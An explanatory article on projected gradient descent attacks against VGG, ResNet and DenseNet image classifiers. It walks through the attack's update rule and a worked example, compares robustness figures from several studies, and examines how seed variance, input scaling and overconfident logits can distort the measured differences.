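# Why Some Image Classifiers Lose More Accuracy Than Others Under Projected Gradient Descent Attacks

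## What is a PGD attack, and how do VGG, ResNet and DenseNet differ?

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is a standard way to test how easily small changes to a picture can fool an image classifier, a program that sorts pictures into classes such as "cat" or "truck". The attack starts with a picture that the classifier labels correctly and changes the pixels in small steps, each chosen to make a mistake more likely. No pixel may move further from its original value than a fixed limit. Two neural networks with nearly the same accuracy on ordinary pictures can lose quite different amounts of it under the same attack. Much of the work on how far network design explains this difference compares the VGG (2014), ResNet (2015) and DenseNet (2016) families.

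Researchers call the altered pictures adversarial examples. Christian Szegedy and colleagues introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) and showed that a change too small to see could switch a network's answer if it was computed rather than random. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) gives the example of a network that labels a photograph "panda" but mislabels a copy that looks identical to the human eye. The problem is older than deep learning. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), lists attacks on linear spam filters from 2004.

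Most studies of PGD set a perturbation budget, written ε, which is the largest change allowed to any single pixel value. Digital images usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change each value by at most eight levels, about 3% of the range. *On Adversarial Robustness* (Devaguptapu, Agarwal and colleagues, 2020) uses this budget and describes it as standard. The budget is meant to be too small to alter the picture's true class, so any change in the classifier's answer counts as an error. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) concede that real attackers face no such limit, but they consider the test useful because a network that fails it will almost certainly fail under more realistic attacks too.

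PGD is a white-box attack, meaning the attacker knows the network's design and all its weights. Few real attackers know that much, but NIST explains that the main reason to assume it is to test a system against the worst case. The assumption also helps when comparing designs, because each network faces a perturbation computed against its own weights rather than another network's.

### The update rule

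Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made PGD the usual yardstick. For a per-pixel limit, one step of the attack is

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign( ∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y) ) )

Here xₜ is the picture after t steps, y is its correct label and θ stands for the network's weights. L is the loss, which training reduces. It is low when the network gives the correct class a high probability and high when it does not. The input gradient, ∇ₓL, measures how fast the loss changes as each pixel value changes. The attacker computes it by backpropagation, which training also uses, but keeps the weights fixed and changes the picture instead.

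The sign function keeps only the sign of each gradient entry and discards its size, so every pixel value moves up or down by the same amount, the step size α. This suits the per-pixel limit because changing one pixel less does not allow a larger change to another, so the attacker has no reason to make smaller changes to pixels that matter little.

Finally, Π is the projection. It pulls any pixel value that has strayed outside the budget back to the nearest allowed value. If a pixel started at level 100 and the budget is eight levels, the attack may place it anywhere from 92 to 108, and a step that reaches 109 ends at 108. (The word "descent" in the name is a little confusing for a method that climbs. The attack descends on the negative of the loss.)

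The attacker chooses the number and size of the steps, the budget and the starting point. Devaguptapu and colleagues take 10 steps of 2/255 within a budget of 8/255. A pixel that starts at its original value and whose gradient keeps the same sign therefore reaches its limit after four steps, and the other six only change pixels whose gradient has changed sign. Attackers often start from a random point within the budget instead of the original image, and may restart the attack from several such points. *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019), for example, counts an image as correctly classified only if no step of any restart produces an error, so adding restarts can lower the measured accuracy but never raise it.

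Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of a handful of images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They concluded that an attack using only gradients would be unlikely to find inputs with much higher loss. Restarts still lowered measured accuracy somewhat. Their hardened classifier for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, kept 93.2% accuracy against 40 steps from one start, 90.4% against 40 steps from each of twenty starts, and 89.3% when each of the twenty runs took 100 steps. A PGD accuracy figure is incomplete without the budget, step count and number of restarts.

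The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced before PGD came into use, is the special case of a single step of full size from the original picture:

x′ = x + ε · sign( ∇ₓ L(θ, x, y) )

FGSM's single step lands exactly on the edge of the budget, so no projection is needed. FGSM relies on the gradient at the starting point remaining a good guide all the way to that edge, whereas PGD recomputes the gradient at each step and can change direction if the loss curves along the way. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, use an intermediate form, an iterative FGSM with T steps of size ε/T, which they treat as a version of PGD. Its steps add up to at most ε, so the image cannot leave the allowed region.

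### A worked example with two inputs

For example, suppose a classifier has two inputs and its score is 3x₁ − 4x₂, where a positive score means the correct class. For the input (0.5, 0.25), the score is 1.5 − 1.0 = 0.5, so the classifier is right. The attack starts from this input, with ε = 0.1 and a step size of 0.05.

To raise the loss, the attack has to lower the score, so it decreases x₁, which has a positive weight, and increases x₂, which has a negative weight.

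| Stage | Input | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Start | (0.50, 0.25) | 0.50 |
| After step 1 | (0.45, 0.30) | 0.15 |
| After step 2 | (0.40, 0.35) | −0.20 |
| Step 3, before projection | (0.35, 0.40) | −0.55 |
| Step 3, after projection | (0.40, 0.35) | −0.20 |

Each step lowers the score by 0.05 × (3 + 4) = 0.35. The second step makes the score negative, so the classifier's prediction becomes wrong. The third step would move each input a total of 0.15 from its starting value, which exceeds the budget of 0.1, so the projection returns both inputs to their values after the second step. FGSM reaches the same point in one step of 0.1, as it always does for a linear classifier, because the gradient is the same everywhere.

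In this example, shifting both inputs by ε lowers the score by 7ε, so the classifier's answer changes once ε exceeds 0.5/7, or about 0.071. With a budget of 0.05, the attack would have failed.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that linear behavior is enough to explain adversarial examples. If a linear classifier has n inputs with weights of average size m, changing each input by ε can move its score by εmn, so the same small change per input has a larger effect when there are more inputs. They tested a linear model that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. FGSM with a budget of 0.25, on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, raised the error rate to 99%. Deep networks are only approximately linear, and only over short distances, so PGD recomputes the gradient at each step.

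### Three ways of connecting layers

VGG, ResNet and DenseNet are all convolutional networks. A convolutional layer slides small filters over the image, and each filter produces a feature map, a grid showing where its pattern occurs. The next layer applies its own filters to those maps, and so on up to the logits, the raw scores for each class. The three families differ mostly in what each layer receives as input.

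In VGG, each layer sees only the output of the layer before it. *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (Simonyan and Zisserman, 2014) builds these networks from 3×3-pixel filters, the smallest size that can capture left, right, up and down. Three stacked 3×3 layers cover the same patch as one layer of 7×7 filters but use 27 weights for every 49 in the single layer. Five pooling layers, which keep the largest value in each 2×2 square, shrink a 224×224 image to a 7×7 grid, and three fully connected layers convert that grid into class scores. The networks have 11 to 19 layers with weights. Most of the weights are near the end, with about 103 million of VGG-16's 138 million parameters in the first fully connected layer.

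Adding more layers to a plain chain of this kind eventually makes it worse. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, trained plain networks of 18 and 34 layers and found that the deeper one made more errors, 28.5% against 27.9%. It also did worse on its own training images, so overfitting could not be the cause. Their remedy was the skip connection. If a small group of layers computes F(x) from its input x, a ResNet passes on

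y = F(x) + x

If those layers aren't useful, training can push F towards zero so that the input passes through unchanged. A skip connection that adds the unmodified input has no parameters. With skip connections, the 34-layer network's error fell to 25.0%, and the same design worked in networks of up to 152 layers.

DenseNet goes further. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2016), in *Densely Connected Convolutional Networks*, divide the network into blocks, and inside a block every layer receives the feature maps of all the layers before it:

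x_ℓ = H_ℓ( [x₀, x₁, …, x_ℓ₋₁] )

where H_ℓ is the work done by layer ℓ and the square brackets mean that the maps are stacked side by side. ResNet adds old and new features together, after which no later layer can separate them. DenseNet concatenates them, so the earlier maps remain available as they were. Each layer can then be narrow. In DenseNet-121 the first block starts with 64 maps and has six layers that contribute 32 each, which makes 256; a transition layer halves that number before the next block begins. The versions for large images have between 121 and 264 layers.

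The table lists typical sizes. The VGG counts come from Simonyan and Zisserman, the ResNet-152 figure from Su and colleagues, and the rest from Devaguptapu and colleagues.

| Family | What a layer receives | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| VGG | The previous layer's output | VGG-16: 138 million; VGG-19: 144 million |
| ResNet | The previous layer's output, with an earlier input added back every two or three layers | ResNet-18: 11.7 million; ResNet-50: 25.6 million; ResNet-152: 60.6 million |
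| DenseNet | The outputs of all earlier layers in its block | DenseNet-121: 8.0 million; DenseNet-169: 14.2 million |

Besides their connections, these families differ in size, depth and use of batch normalization. VGG-16 has about seventeen times as many parameters as DenseNet-121 and roughly an eighth of the depth. ResNet and DenseNet use batch normalization, a layer that rescales activations with statistics of the training batch. The original VGG does not, although many later studies add it. "Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition" could credit its gain to skip connections because the plain and residual networks it compared had the same depth, width and number of parameters. A stock VGG-16 and a stock DenseNet-121 are not matched in this way, so if one resists PGD better, their connections are only one of several possible reasons.

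### The test images

Most of the evidence comes from three collections of labelled images. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, all in colour and 32×32 pixels, in 10 classes. CIFAR-100 has the same format and number of images but 100 classes. The version of ImageNet used in these studies has 1,000 classes, about 1.3 million training images and 50,000 validation images. Researchers commonly crop ImageNet images to 224×224 pixels.

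With three colour values per pixel, a CIFAR image gives the attacker 3,072 numbers to adjust, and an ImageNet crop gives 150,528. By the εmn argument, the larger number should help the attacker on ImageNet, but only if the average weight m does not shrink as n grows. Some ImageNet results, including those of Devaguptapu and colleagues, also use top-5 accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if the right class is among the network's five best guesses, so they are not comparable with the top-1 figures usual for CIFAR.

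### Training and measures of vulnerability

Standard training uses unaltered images only. It looks for weights θ that make the average loss L(θ, x, y) over the training set as small as possible. Adversarial training, in the form Mądry and colleagues gave it, minimizes the loss after an attack:

minimize over θ the average of [ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ], with no entry of δ larger than ε

Nobody can solve the attacker's problem, the inner maximum, exactly for a large network, so PGD is used to approximate it. For each batch of images, the training program runs the attack against the current weights, then updates the weights on the attacked images with their correct labels. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of two pixel levels each and limited the total change to eight levels per pixel, which added seven gradient computations to every update. The method usually also lowers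 accuracy somewhat on unaltered images.

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a network classifies correctly, and robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. Accuracy loss is clean accuracy minus robust accuracy, in percentage points. Robust accuracy and accuracy loss can rank networks differently. Suppose one network has 95% clean and 25% robust accuracy, and another has 85% and 20%. The first has higher robust accuracy but also a larger loss, 70 points against 65, so whether it is "more vulnerable" depends on the measure. Su and colleagues report another measure, the attack success rate among images the network originally classified correctly. That rate is about 74% for the first network and 76% for the second, so the first is less vulnerable by this measure.

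Minimum distortion is the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the model's prediction on a given image, so it doesn't depend on a fixed budget. It is 0.071 in the two-input example, and studies usually report its average or median over many images. Su and colleagues estimate it by binary search, trying a smaller ε when the attack succeeds and a larger one when it fails. Robust accuracy at a budget ε is the share of images that the network classifies correctly and whose minimum distortion is greater than ε. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) accordingly plots robust accuracy as a curve over a range of budgets. A single reported accuracy is one point on such a curve, and if the curves of two networks cross, their ranking can change between budgets such as 2/255 and 8/255.

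Both measures depend on how good the attack is because, as Carlini and colleagues point out, the true worst case is usually impossible to compute. An attack that misses an adversarial example makes robust accuracy look too high, and one that finds a larger perturbation than necessary overstates the minimum distortion. Both errors make the network look more robust than it is, and their size can vary between designs. For example, gradient masking, in which a model's gradients are a poor guide for the attack, can inflate one network's results more than another's. Later studies therefore often add AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, to plain PGD.

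## How much accuracy do ordinarily trained networks lose?

After standard training, VGG, ResNet and DenseNet networks lose most of their accuracy to PGD at a budget of 8/255. Devaguptapu and colleagues compared the three families directly, using five networks that had 93% to 95% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 but only 20% to 26% under attack. On CIFAR-100, the same designs kept 4% to 7%. The differences between designs are small compared with the loss all five share, and a few are small enough to be due to chance.

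Adversarially trained networks keep far more accuracy. However, Valentim, Antunes and Lourenço (2026) object in *NERO-Net* that much of the work on design and robustness relies on them, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the design from the effect of the training. Standard training avoids this problem, but they expect strong attacks to push the accuracy of ordinarily trained networks close to zero, leaving little difference between designs to compare. They therefore used FGSM, a weaker attack, to choose among their own candidate designs.

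### Five networks under one attack

Devaguptapu and colleagues tested ResNet-18, ResNet-50, DenseNet-121, DenseNet-169 and a VGG-16 with batch normalization. They used published weights or trained a network themselves until it reached the accuracy in its original paper, then ran their ten-step PGD against each one.

These are the CIFAR-10 results. The last two columns follow from the first two by subtraction and division.

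| Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Accuracy loss (points) | Share of clean accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-169 | 94.74% | 26.21% | 68.53 | 27.7% |
| ResNet-18 | 93.48% | 24.27% | 69.21 | 26.0% |
| DenseNet-121 | 94.76% | 24.06% | 70.70 | 25.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 94.38% | 23.45% | 70.93 | 24.8% |
| VGG-16 | 94.07% | 20.03% | 74.04 | 21.3% |

The networks rank in the same order by robust accuracy, accuracy loss and share of accuracy kept, because their clean accuracies lie within 1.3 points of one another. DenseNet-169 does best and VGG-16 worst, and their robust accuracies differ by 6.2 points. AutoPGD with ten random restarts lowered each network's robust accuracy by one to two points but did not change the order.

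Not every gap in the table deserves an explanation. With 10,000 test images, a score near 24% has a standard error of about 0.4 points, and the difference between two such scores has one of about 0.6 if their errors are independent. ResNet-18 beats DenseNet-121 by 0.21 points, or 21 images, which means nothing. Even the 0.82 points between ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 could be luck in the choice of test images. VGG-16 is a different matter, since it trails the next network by 3.4 points, and DenseNet-169 leads by 1.9. (This calculation leaves out the luck of the training run, which may well be larger.)

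The scores are also higher than some other work would suggest. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reported 0.01% accuracy for an ordinarily trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 under ten PGD steps. Part of the accuracy that the five networks kept may therefore reflect a weakness in the attack.

### How the measure decides the order on CIFAR-100

With ten times as many classes to choose from, every network does worse on CIFAR-100, attacked or not.

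| Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Accuracy loss (points) | Share of clean accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-169 | 82.44% | 7.37% | 75.07 | 8.9% |
| DenseNet-121 | 78.71% | 7.28% | 71.43 | 9.2% |
| ResNet-18 | 63.87% | 6.05% | 57.82 | 9.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 73.09% | 5.63% | 67.46 | 7.7% |
| VGG-16 | 72.05% | 4.27% | 67.78 | 5.9% |

The clean accuracies now differ by almost 19 points, and the measures rank the networks differently. DenseNet-169 has the highest accuracy under attack but also loses the most points. ResNet-18 loses the fewest points and keeps the largest share of its clean accuracy, although it classifies 132 fewer attacked images correctly than DenseNet-169.

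Accuracy loss is a poor measure for comparing networks whose clean accuracies differ this much. DenseNet-169 lost 75 points, more than ResNet-18's entire clean accuracy. A network that classifies few images correctly can't lose many, so poor classifiers can look more robust than they are.

The share of clean accuracy kept under attack corrects for the starting level, and it is close to the complement of the attack success rate that Su and colleagues use. But it can penalize a network for classifying more clean images correctly. DenseNet-169 correctly classifies many clean images that ResNet-18 gets wrong, and these are probably harder images, on which its answers are less secure. If PGD overturns most of those answers, the share falls, even if DenseNet-169 does just as well as ResNet-18 on the images that both classify correctly. Robust accuracy is the natural figure for someone who is choosing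 a network and expects attacks, while the share kept is more informative about how easily an attacker can overturn a correct answer.

Devaguptapu and colleagues propose a combined measure, the harmonic robustness score, which is the harmonic mean of clean accuracy C and robust accuracy A:

HRS = 2CA / (C + A)

The harmonic mean of clean accuracy (C) and robust accuracy (A) gives each network a single score. For DenseNet-169 on CIFAR-100, the score is 2 × 82.44 × 7.37 / 89.81, or 13.5, the highest of the five networks. ResNet-18 scores 11.1 and VGG-16 scores 8.1. When A is far below C, the score is close to 2A and depends little on C. On CIFAR-100, the score ranks the five networks in the same order as robust accuracy does.

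A small accuracy loss can be misleading when a network was already inaccurate before the attack. In *Testing the limits*, Zarras, Kollarou and colleagues (2025) ran PGD against five networks, including VGG11 and MobileNetV2, a light design for phones. They credit MobileNetV2 with strong resistance to PGD across their datasets, and on CIFAR-10 it lost only 11 percentage points, compared with 38 for VGG11 and 43 for a simple convolutional network. But MobileNetV2 classified only 18% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, where guessing among the ten classes would give 10%, and the attack reduced its accuracy to 7%. The simple network lost the most accuracy, falling from 61% to 18%, but still had the highest accuracy under attack.

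### Are DenseNets "always more robust"?

In Devaguptapu and colleagues' paper, both DenseNets had higher robust accuracy than both ResNets and VGG-16 on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, under both PGD and AutoPGD. On CIFAR-10, however, ResNet-18 finished ahead of DenseNet-121, by 24.27% to 24.06% under PGD and by 23.13% to 22.66% under AutoPGD. The caption of the figure covering all three datasets, "DenseNets are always more robust," is therefore wrong for CIFAR-10.

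That exception is too small to make ResNet-18 the better network. The results support a weaker claim, that DenseNet-169 kept the most accuracy on all three datasets, while DenseNet-121 was level with the ResNets on CIFAR-10 and ahead of them on the other two. Even this claim does not hold beyond the datasets in the figure, because VGG-16 kept more accuracy than either DenseNet on a collection of flower photographs in the same study.

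DenseNet-121's lead over ResNet-50 did not reappear in a later comparison either. In *Systematic Evaluation of Robustness in Fine-tuned Models*, John and Behmanush (2026) took both networks with ImageNet weights and trained them further on smaller datasets for 60 epochs, or passes through the training images. They ran PGD at budgets from 0.001 to 0.5 and reported the highest and lowest accuracy over that range.

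| Network and dataset | Clean accuracy | Highest PGD accuracy | Lowest PGD accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 92.44% | 49.39% | 23.20% |
| DenseNet-121, CIFAR-10 | 88.37% | 48.71% | 17.60% |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 73.18% | 22.36% | 6.53% |
| DenseNet-121, CIFAR-100 | 66.05% | 21.70% | 5.59% |

ResNet-50 is more accurate than DenseNet-121 throughout, but it also led before the attack, by four points on CIFAR-10 and seven on CIFAR-100. At the networks' highest accuracies under PGD, DenseNet-121 kept a larger share of its clean accuracy, 55% against 53% on CIFAR-10 and 33% against 31% on CIFAR-100. At their lowest, ResNet-50 kept the larger share on CIFAR-10, 25% against 20%, and the two were nearly level on CIFAR-100. The lowest figures deserve little weight, because a budget of half the pixel range lets an attacker turn any picture plain gray, and a working attack with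 that budget should not leave a ten-class network with 23% accuracy.

### Do deeper networks lose less?

*Depth, Breadth, and Complexity* (Juraev, Abdukhamidov and colleagues, 2022) compared networks of different depths within the VGG, ResNet and DenseNet families, testing twelve models with 1,000 images for each white-box attack. PGD succeeded less often on the deeper ImageNet models, and ResNet-152 and DenseNet-201 were among the hardest to fool.

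They also ran HopSkipJump, an attack that uses only a network's answers and not its gradients, on 200 images. It needed larger changes to fool deeper networks, and the largest for DenseNet-201. This suggests that misleading gradients were not the only reason deeper networks resisted PGD, since such gradients would not obviously make HopSkipJump need larger changes too.

Juraev and colleagues call these results preliminary. Their three-page paper presents them in graphs, without a table of success rates, and the attack settings are given only in an online code repository. With 1,000 images, a success rate near 50% has a standard error of 1.6 percentage points, so the graphs reliably show only the broad trend. It is also unclear whether an image the model misclassified before the attack counts as a successful attack. If it does, part of the trend may come from the deeper models' better clean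 accuracy.

Deeper networks were not consistently more robust in the CIFAR results of Devaguptapu and colleagues. DenseNet-169 had higher robust accuracy than DenseNet-121, by 2.2 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.1 on CIFAR-100, but ResNet-50 had lower robust accuracy than ResNet-18, by 0.8 and 0.4 points. On ImageNet, where Juraev and colleagues observed their trend, the deeper network did better in both families. Depth may therefore help on ImageNet without helping much on small images, though two networks per family are too few to be sure.

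Depth and size usually grow together within a family, so Juraev and colleagues also compared seven networks of very different designs, including VGG-19, ResNet-152 and DenseNet-161, under three white-box attacks. They concluded that parameter count plays no important role. This is less surprising than it sounds, because most of VGG's parameters are in a single layer, so comparing parameter counts across families means comparing very different things.

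### Networks of equal size

VGG, ResNet and DenseNet differ in too many ways for a comparison between them to isolate the effect of any one difference. *Neural Architecture Design and Robustness* (Jung, Lukasik and Keuper, 2023) uses networks that are easier to compare, from a published collection called NAS-Bench-201. These networks differ only in the wiring of one repeated unit, the cell. A cell has four nodes, which hold feature maps, and six edges between them. Each edge carries a 1×1 convolution, a 3×3 convolution, 3×3 average pooling, a skip connection or nothing.

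Five choices for each of six edges give 5⁶ = 15,625 cells. Many of these are equivalent, which leaves 6,466 distinct designs. Each design was trained in the same way for 200 epochs, separately on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a reduced version of ImageNet, for a total of 19,398 trained networks. Jung and colleagues attacked all of them with FGSM, 40-step PGD, AutoPGD and Square Attack, a random search that needs no gradients.

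To hold size constant, they compared the 408 designs with exactly two 3×3 convolutions and no 1×1 convolutions. Pooling, skip connections and empty edges add no parameters, so all 408 have the same number. On CIFAR-10, the designs' mean adversarial accuracy ranged from 21% to 40%. These means cover all four attacks and budgets that start at a tenth of a pixel level, so they are not comparable with the 20% to 26% that Devaguptapu and colleagues measured at 8/255. The ratio is still informative, because it shows that wiring was associated with an almost twofold difference in accuracy when size and training were held fixed.

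Luck in training must account for some of this spread, because Jung and colleagues had only one trained network per design and dataset. If all 408 designs were equally robust and differed only by normally distributed chance, the best and worst would typically lie about six standard deviations apart. The standard deviation would have to be roughly three points for chance to explain the whole range. That is possible, but it would be large for an average over so many attacks and budgets.

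Among the 408 networks, most of the twenty best stack their convolutions, with one on the edge from the cell's input to its first inner node and the other on an edge leading on from that node. None of the twenty has a convolution running straight from the cell's input to its output, and Jung and colleagues suspect that such a shortcut makes a network more sensitive. A plain skip connection along the same route seemed to do no harm as long as stacked convolutions ran beside it. Stacked convolutions with the skip are close to an ordinary ResNet block, and without it they resemble VGG, so the pattern does not favour one family over the other.

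Jung and colleagues describe the pattern as a first observation and the benefit of stacking as a hypothesis. There are fifteen ways to place two convolutions on six edges, some of them duplicates, and only two match the pattern. Its frequency among the best twenty is therefore at least suggestive. A proper test would deliberately rewire networks and train each version several times.

They examined single changes to the network with the highest clean accuracy. Replacing one of its 3×3 convolutions with average pooling removed parameters and lowered its clean accuracy, but raised its mean adversarial accuracy. Across the whole collection, however, larger networks were generally more robust. This does not contradict Juraev and colleagues, because extra parameters in NAS-Bench-201 always come from extra convolutions in the same places, which is not true when comparing VGG-19 with DenseNet-161.

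Under PGD with a budget of only 1/255, the best of the collection's 6,466 designs kept 59% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Designs that search programs had picked for clean accuracy alone fell from about 94% to between 40% and 41%.

### How much depends on the training run?

A number called the seed determines a network's random starting weights and the order of its training images, so training the same design with another seed produces a slightly different network. Attributing a two-point gap to design requires knowing how much robust accuracy varies between seeds. Devaguptapu and colleagues do not report this variation for their VGG, ResNet and DenseNet models.

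Their paper also reports results for four networks with randomly assembled cells. Mean clean accuracy was 95.57% ± 0.40 and mean PGD accuracy was 14.47% ± 4.70, so robust accuracy varied more than ten times as much. The four networks differed in wiring as well as in seed, so the 4.70 overstates the variation due to training alone. The spread shrank to ±0.35 in a test, repeated four times, that combined several small random networks into one classifier, but combining networks averages out much of the random variation.

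The standard deviation between seeds for a single ResNet or DenseNet is unknown and could lie anywhere between those figures. If it were one point, the difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of 1.4 points. DenseNet-169's lead of 1.9 points on CIFAR-10 could then easily be due to chance, but VGG-16's deficit of 3.4 points would still be unusually large.

*On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) gives a reason to take the problem seriously.

 

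That paper measures certified robustness, the share of inputs for which a mathematical proof rules out any successful perturbation within the budget. Over ten seeds of the same model, certified robustness had a standard deviation of 28.8%, and the best and worst seeds differed by 83%. The paper cites a 2021 study by Picard in which 50 seeds of ResNet-50 on ImageNet differed in clean accuracy by at most 0.5%. A proof can fail on an image that no attack would break, so PGD accuracy may vary much less across seeds than certified robustness does. Even so, stable clean accuracy does not guarantee stable robustness.

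The 2025 and 2026 comparisons do little to show how much results vary between training runs. Zarras and colleagues ran each attack five times per model and averaged the results, which reduces random variation from the attack but not from training. John and Behmanush report no repeated training runs.

Even without adversarial training, the way a single design is trained can make a large difference to how much accuracy it keeps under attack. In *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026), an ordinarily trained ResNet-18 kept 46.08% on CIFAR-10, against 5% to 6% for plain networks of four and six layers. Pretraining raised the ResNet-18's score to 67.61%. The attack was a 250-step PGD that limits the overall length of the change (the square root of the summed squares) instead of the change to each pixel, so the scores are not comparable with those at 8/255.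 But pretraining alone added 21.5 points, over three times the gap between DenseNet-169 and VGG-16 in Devaguptapu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results.

Longer training can also raise accuracy under attack. Valentim and colleagues' best design kept 33% accuracy under FGSM after the short training used in their search, and 47% after further standard training. Its clean accuracy rose from 87% to 93%. Devaguptapu and colleagues matched their networks to published accuracies rather than using a common training recipe, so VGG-16's training could explain some of its deficit.

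## Are the measured differences real or a fault of the attack?

At least part of the measured difference between ordinarily trained networks is probably a fault of the attack. The five networks that Devaguptapu and colleagues tested kept 20% to 26% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255. Other researchers ran PGD against similar networks at the same budget and left them with almost no accuracy. Mądry and colleagues found this for a ResNet and a copy with layers ten times as wide, and MadryLab, a research group at MIT, reported it for ResNet-50.

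| Ordinarily trained network | Clean accuracy | PGD accuracy at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 (Mądry and colleagues) | 92.7% | 0.8% |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 (Mądry and colleagues) | 95.2% | 3.5% |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 (MadryLab) | 95.25% | 0.00% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet (MadryLab) | 76.13% | 0.01% |

Zhang and colleagues reduced a ResNet-18's accuracy to 0.01% in ten steps, making it a fourth CIFAR-10 network below 4%. Differences in training might explain some of the gap between these four networks and Devaguptapu and colleagues' five, but it would be odd if all five had happened to train so much better.

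If every design's accuracy really falls to about zero at a budget of 8/255, measured accuracies of 20% to 26% can't rank the designs by robustness at that budget. They could rank them at a smaller budget that the attack used by mistake, which would still be informative. But the differences could instead reflect how badly the attack worked on each network, and then they wouldn't be useful for comparing robustness.

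### Steps, step size and scaling

An attack with K steps of size α can move a pixel value by at most Kα. From a random start, a pixel may have to cross the whole allowed range of 2ε. In some of their tests, Mądry and colleagues used 100 steps of 2.5ε/100, which add up to 2.5ε, enough to reach the edge from any starting point with a little to spare. Steps can also be too large. If α is 2ε or more, every step moves each pixel to one limit or the other, so the attack never tries the values in between.

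Neither fault is likely here. Devaguptapu and colleagues used ten steps of 2/255, which add up to 2.5ε, and ten steps were enough for Zhang and colleagues.

A mistake in input scaling is a more plausible explanation. Most networks take rescaled pixel values. The program subtracts each colour channel's average and divides by its standard deviation, which for CIFAR-10 is roughly a quarter of the pixel range. If the attack then adds 8/255 to the rescaled values, the actual pixels change by only about 2/255. Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026), in *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, avoid this by converting each image back to pixel units, attacking it there, and rescaling the result before passing it to the network.

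Under FGSM, Devaguptapu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks had 50% to 54% accuracy, while the two ResNets of Mądry and colleagues had 27.5% and 32.7%. FGSM takes a single step, so the number of steps can't explain this gap. Whatever weakened PGD seems to have weakened FGSM too. Either a scaling error or very confident networks would weaken both attacks.

### Why very confident networks can defeat the attack

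PGD usually tries to raise the cross-entropy loss, L = −log p, where p is the probability that the network gives the correct class. If z_y is the logit of the correct class, and z_j and p_j are the logit and probability of a wrong class j, the input gradient is

∇L = −(1 − p) · ∇z_y + Σ p_j · ∇z_j

where the sum runs over the wrong classes. Their probabilities add up to 1 − p, so the whole gradient shrinks as p approaches 1. With only one rival class, it simplifies to

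∇L = −(1 − p) · ∇m, with 1 − p = 1 / (1 + eᵐ)

where m = z_y − z_j is the margin. At a margin of 20, 1 − p is about 2×10⁻⁹.

In exact arithmetic, shrinking the gradient this much would not affect the attack, because the sign step uses only the gradient's sign, which stays the same. But most programs store numbers in 32-bit floating point, where the largest number below 1 is about 1 − 6×10⁻⁸. A probability of 1 − 2×10⁻⁹ therefore rounds to exactly 1, and the factor 1 − p becomes exactly 0. The rival class's probability does not round to 0, because the format is much more precise near 0 than near 1.

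| Margin | 1 − p | Factor on ∇z_y in 32 bits | Factor on ∇z_j in 32 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7×10⁻³ | kept | kept |
| 10 | 5×10⁻⁵ | kept | kept |
| 20 | 2×10⁻⁹ | 0 | kept |
| 110 | 2×10⁻⁴⁸ | 0 | 0 |

At a margin of 20, then, the gradient still includes the term that raises the rival's logit but not the term that lowers the correct one. The attack may still succeed. When both factors are zero, the gradient and its sign are zero everywhere, so no pixel moves, however many steps the attack takes. Sometimes only some pixels move, because backpropagation multiplies the tiny factors by weights in layer after layer and some of the products round to zero. With 16-bit numbers, which some programs use for speed, the rival's factor also rounds to zero at a margin of about 17.

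The two-input classifier from the worked example had a score of 0.5 and a minimum distortion of 0.071. Multiplying both weights by 40 raises the score to 20 but changes neither the predictions nor the minimum distortion, so the new classifier is just as easy to fool. But an attack whose gradient has rounded to zero will fail against it at any budget, making it look perfectly robust when the two are compared.

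Standard training tends to push networks in this direction. Once a network classifies all its training images correctly, it can go on lowering the cross-entropy loss just by making its logits larger. A design that fits the training images early spends more of the schedule doing this, so two designs with the same minimum distortion can finish with different margins, and the one with larger margins can score higher under PGD. The wide ResNet's 3.5% against the narrow one's 0.8% might be partly an effect of this kind. (A larger margin can also be real protection, if the logits don't become correspondingly more sensitive to the pixels.)

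One check is to attack the margin between logits instead of the cross-entropy, because the margin's gradient does not shrink as the network becomes confident. When Mądry and colleagues did this to their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, its accuracy was 46.8% after 30 steps on the margin, compared with 45.8% after 20 steps on the cross-entropy, so confidence was not protecting that network. Devaguptapu and colleagues report neither margins nor a test of this kind for theirs.

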